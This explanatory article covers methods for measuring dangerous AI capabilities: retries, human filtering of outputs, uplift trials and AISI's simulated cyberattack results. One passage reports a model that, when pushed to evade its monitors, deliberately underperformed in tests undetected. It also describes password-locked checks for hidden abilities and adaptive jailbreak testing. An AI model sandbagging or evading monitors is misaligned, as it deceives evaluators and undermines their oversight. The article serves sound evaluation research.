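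A claim that a model can't do something is different, because one genuine success refutes it. Kaur treats this case separately and notes that the strength of the evidence then depends on how likely the test is to report a false success. Testers should therefore check that the model didn't guess the answer or find it online.

These calculations assume independent trials. Kaur corrects for groups of similar prompts the way survey statisticians correct for interviews with members of one family. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten and the results within each group had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent prompts. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the model's last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Running one prompt 100 times provides little evidence about what a better prompt would achieve.

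A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. If a model deliberately fails whenever it detects a test, 3,000 failures all have the same cause and provide almost no evidence about its ability.

As a precaution, evaluators can try the test procedure on a model known to have the ability. If the procedure often fails to reveal the ability in that model, a new model's failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur found that developers often build such reference models but almost never report their scores. METR suggests a harder check, using a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should get the same score with and without the password.

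### Measuring how well people filter

A developer can measure filtering directly by showing people a mixture of right and wrong outputs from the model and asking which ones they would act on. Specialists mark the outputs beforehand. Experts and novices then judge them, and the developer records each group's true acceptance rate $t$, false acceptance rate $f$ and time per output. With these figures and the model's success rate on each question, the developer can calculate a table like the one for the 100 questions and estimate how much work filtering takes. At 15 minutes per answer, the expert in that example would spend almost two and a half hours on the average question.

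Showing that $f$ is low requires testing experts on many wrong outputs. If an expert rejects all 60 wrong outputs in a set, $f$ could still be as high as 5%. At $p = 0.08$ and $t = 0.9$, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) could then be anywhere from about 60% to 100%. To show that $f$ is below 1%, experts would have to reject about 300 wrong outputs without accepting any, which takes 75 hours at 15 minutes each. It's better to use 300 different outputs than to have ten experts judge the same 30, because one persuasive mistake might fool several of them.

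The share of right outputs in the set can also affect the results. If half the outputs are right, participants may become more trusting than they would be with a model that is right 8% of the time. A realistic set avoids this problem but needs 1,150 wrong outputs for every 100 right ones. A compromise is to give most participants a balanced set and a few a realistic one, then compare their acceptance rates.

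Mistakes in the answer key can make experts look worse than they are. Suppose 5% of the outputs marked wrong are actually right, and the experts accept 90% of right outputs and 1% of wrong ones. Their measured $f$ would be about 5.5%. At $p = 0.08$, the developer would estimate a precision of 59% when the true figure is 89%, and so would underestimate how much the model helps experts. Specialists should therefore re-mark any "wrong" output that several experts accepted.

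People may also judge answers differently when the stakes are real. Participants paid a flat fee might be careless, or the warning that some outputs are wrong might make them more suspicious than usual. Real users can also ask the model follow-up questions, look things up or run tests. Testers can allow all of this and measure $t$ and $f$ again, but it may not always help. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than they would have by copying its direct answers.

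Testers can't give strangers correct instructions for something dangerous, so they would need a harmless subject that calls for similar judgement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that researchers first check whether results on the harmless task predict results on related tasks. It suggests that these results should explain at least a quarter of the variation between tasks. That minimum is low for a decision about catastrophic harm, since it allows three quarters to go unexplained.

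The test would also need new outputs for each new model, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. Still, it is much quicker than a trial in which people attempt a whole project, so developers could use it to decide when such a trial is necessary.

For the full trial, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-alone results, researchers can't tell whether people filtered its answers or copied them. The paper also recommends recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold improvement.

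That smallest effect largely determines how many people the trial needs. If 5% of people succeed without the model, detecting a rise to 25% takes roughly 80 people in each group, about as many as in the eight-week laboratory trial of biology novices. Detecting a rise to 10% takes roughly 720 in each group.

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the model is safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test instead. The developer decides in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, then has to show that the plausible range for the true effect lies entirely below that level. A small, noisy trial will fail this test even if its two groups do equally well.

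### What testers report now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

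AISI published these counts, so anyone can estimate coverage. Based on the April result, three attempts would include a complete attack about 71% of the time. But with only ten attempts, the success rate in April could have been anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the improvement in May could be luck.

The step count also shows how far the failed attempts got. If the three successful attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. A user who could take over at that point would have about 14 steps left instead of 32.

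In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The newer version completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A reassuring test result can therefore go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same.

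An attacker would easily recognise success in these simulations, so coverage is a reasonable measure of what repeated attempts could achieve there. But the simulated networks have no active defenders and don't penalise the model for setting off alarms, whereas a real attacker might be stopped before making ten attempts.

AISI reports average success rates on shorter hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview solved an average of 73% of the expert-level puzzles over five runs. The share it solved at least once in those runs could be anywhere from 73% to almost 100%, depending on whether it failed the same puzzles each time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, also reports averages, including 52% on tests of evasion.

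Publishing both first-attempt and multiple-attempt scores can show how much retrying helps. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the model's launch, gives both for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. With retries, Sol solved 29% of the tasks it had initially failed, and Astra solved 93%, so a first-attempt failure by Astra is much weaker evidence that a persistent user couldn't get a solution from it.

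OpenAI already accounts for persistent attackers when it tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In one set of tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful against $n$ attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Developers who assume an attacker will keep trying after a refusal should also assume the attacker will keep trying after a wrong answer.

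Some published results don't make clear what the tester counted. Kaur describes a test from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is closer to coverage at five attempts than to the rate for a single response, which readers can't work out. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

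### A range instead of a single score

Coverage assumes a perfect checker, so treating it as the success rate users will achieve can greatly exaggerate the risk. In the example with 100 questions, coverage was 40%, but the novice ended up with right answers to only 10% of the questions. A developer who restricted a model based on coverage alone could take it away from legitimate users without making anyone much safer.

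A better evaluation would report a range from single-attempt accuracy to coverage at a stated number of attempts, and show where measured users fall within it if such results exist. In the example, the range is 8% to 40% at 20 attempts, with novices at 10% and experts at 32%. If nobody has measured the users, the developer can still consider how users could check the model's answers. Someone solving a hacking puzzle knows immediately when an attempt has worked, so the top of the range is realistic. Results will probably be much closer to the bottom if users must wait months to learn whether advice was good. Where the possible harm is severe and an expert might have a good way to check answers, it is safer to assume the top of the range until a test shows otherwise.

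Users' results can fall outside this range. People can do worse than the model alone, as they did in the study of medical chatbots, or better than coverage if they write better prompts or repair wrong answers. Testers should therefore report repairable failures separately, for example by stating that a specialist could correct the model's best answer within two hours on 15 of the 60 questions it never solved. Adding those 15 to the coverage figure would hide that only some users could make the repairs.

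A range also needs a description of the user and tools it applies to. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the argument lacked such details, so outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" included the tools around it, or which employees would use the model and for what.

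Barrett and colleagues suggest that a claim with stated limits may also be easier to defend than a claim that a model poses no risk. For instance, a developer might claim that a biology graduate with internet access and 50 attempts has at most a 5% chance of getting a usable answer to a particular question. Other testers could check that claim, and would know which part to test again when a new model came out.
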